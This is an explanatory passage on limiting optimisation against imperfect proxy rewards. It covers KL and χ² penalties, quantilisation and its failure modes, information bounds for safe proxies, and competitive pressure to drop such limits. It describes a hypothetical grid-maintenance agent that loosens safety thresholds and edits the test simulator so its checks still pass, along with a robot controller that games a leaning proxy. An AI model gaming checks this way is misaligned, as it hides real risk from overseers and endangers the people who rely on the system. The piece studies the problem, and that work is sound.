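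Compared with training on the true reward, the χ² limit lost 16 per cent of the possible improvement in traffic and 14 per cent in glucose, but 89 per cent in the epidemic test. A KL limit on visited states did somewhat better in the epidemic test, at −10.24, so χ² was not always the best measure. These figures are optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward in each case, which an operator who cannot measure true reward could not identify. Limits on visited states did, however, work over a wider range of strengths than limits on actions.

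### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, proposed a limit called quantilisation, which does not require estimating the proxy's correlation with the true reward. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy score, then chooses at random from the top fraction q, in the proportions the reference would use. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the method with the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and whose objective does not count the harm of causing a crash.

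No action is then more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. If an action's hidden harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the reference. For example, an expected harm of 0.001 under the reference becomes at most 0.1 at q = 0.01. The operator has to know that harmful actions are rare under the reference, but not which actions are harmful.

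Reducing q raises this bound faster than it raises the score. Suppose scores under the reference are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true value is the score minus the hidden cost, and the reference's expected cost is 0.01 in the same units.

| Fraction q | Average score | Highest expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the reference) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
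| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best at a moderate q. A quantiliser also cannot choose an excellent action that the reference never takes.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantiliser's guarantee depends on the assumption about hidden costs. If the proxy can also omit benefits of any size, the quantiliser has no guarantee, and copying the reference is the only strategy that has one. Suppose half of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. The reference looks harmless on average, but if the harmful half has higher proxy scores, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions.

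Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks by training them to imitate the highest-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations. In one task, the true goal was for a hopping robot to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and a controller trained only on the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers achieved a higher true score than proxy-trained controllers on all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on a driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task that met the theory's assumption about hidden costs. Carey had 380 pinball demonstrations, so q = 0.01 leaves only about four, which may be too few to imitate well.

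The guarantee weakens when a controller quantilises every decision separately. Suppose the reference switches a phone between stations at random in 10 per cent of decisions, and switching always gives higher momentary throughput. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser switches every time. The data lost to interruptions rises tenfold, as the bound allows. But if the network disconnects any phone that switches ten times in a row, the risk of disconnection rises far more, because over ten decisions the reference has a one in ten billion chance of producing such a run and the quantiliser is certain to produce it. In general, a sequence of n decisions can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely.

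The operator can avoid this by ranking whole ten-decision sequences and sampling from the top tenth. The chance of ten switches in a row then rises only tenfold, to one in a billion. The gain in proxy score is also much smaller, since these sequences contain just under three switches on average instead of ten.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

All of these limits assume that the operator cannot simply write a good enough proxy. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about the true reward a proxy would need in order to be safe without any limit. Let v be the average true reward from fully optimising a reward function that has nothing to do with the true one, and s the standard deviation of the true reward that results. Let T be the safety threshold, and let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. Attainability is the chance that a fully informed agent could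 bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. To reach T on average, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × KL(T ‖ v + s/2)

bits of information about the true reward. The KL term compares two yes-or-no events with probabilities T and v + s/2.

If T is 0.5 and v + s/2 is 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, or 2.3 trillion if p is one in a trillion. The number is large because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy must identify many good outcomes in case the agent cannot reach some of them.

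Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the software passes simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent relaxes the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Both parts of the proxy improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

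The size of the bound depends on the assumption that nothing can be inferred about the value of one outcome from the value of another. The extension to groups of similar outcomes relaxes this, but Marklund and colleagues argue that p may stay tiny if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. That may be true of narrow groups, but a broad group, such as every day on which the whole city has power, contains outcomes that a good controller could reach in most environments. If p is one half, the bound falls to 4.7 bits. Engineers can define acceptable results this broadly for many controllers, so the theorem does not establish that a safe proxy would be too long to write.

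The theorem also assumes that which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to which are desirable. This is doubtful for designed equipment, because engineers usually make good outcomes easy to reach and dangerous ones hard. The theorem covers only rewards that depend on outcomes and stay fixed. An objective that also scored the grid agent's actions could rule out editing the simulator.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can be useful even when the proxy contains very little information, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information which, when optimised at some level of pressure, gives a better result than the best policy chosen without any information. If the conditions of the first theorem also hold, fully optimising that proxy would be catastrophic, so some intermediate pressure is better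 than either extreme.

The proof uses a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. As pressure increases from zero, the true value first rises at a rate proportional to how much the reference policies differ in true value, so a small amount of pressure must help. But the theorem does not show whether the designer's own proxy has this property, how large the gain is, or where it ends. Optimising a proxy whose errors are correlated with bad outcomes could do harm from the start.

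In this model, a KL penalty on the choice of policy limits the agent's capability, but the agent still knows its environment perfectly. Training a smaller network or giving a controller less data may also reduce its capability, but the theorem does not establish that either would have the same effect.

### Forgone gains and competition

Limits can sacrifice real improvements. In the epidemic test, the χ² limit prevented harm but gave up most of the possible gain. All of these methods also depend on the reference policy, because a controller that must stay close to a poor reference will probably be poor as well.

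The operator can recover some of the loss by working in stages. At each stage, it trains a new policy within the limit, measures the policy's true performance, and uses it as the next reference if performance has improved. Without that measurement, the stages only weaken the limit. Three rounds of quantilisation with q = 0.1 can make a harmful action 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy with human feedback while the system runs. This could reduce the need for tight limits, but they do not establish when it would prevent a catastrophe.

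Competition can make limits harder to keep when customers choose a network by its advertised speed, which is the proxy, and discover dropped calls only after signing a contract. The operator then has a reason to remove a limit that stops training before true performance falls. If customers can see the difference in performance before they sign, the operator should have no reason to remove the limit, because it makes the product better.

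It also changes if part of the harm falls on others. Suppose two operators share a radio band. An operator that removes its limit gains 2 but causes 3 of interference, which the two bear equally. Each operator then gains 0.5 by removing its own limit, whatever the other does. If both remove their limits, each ends up 1 worse off than if both had kept them.

A shared rule could prevent this, but an operator could easily evade a rule that only capped KL divergence by naming an aggressive policy as its reference and staying very close to it. The rule would also have to specify the reference policy, or require evidence that the reference policy performs acceptably on measures the operator did not choose.
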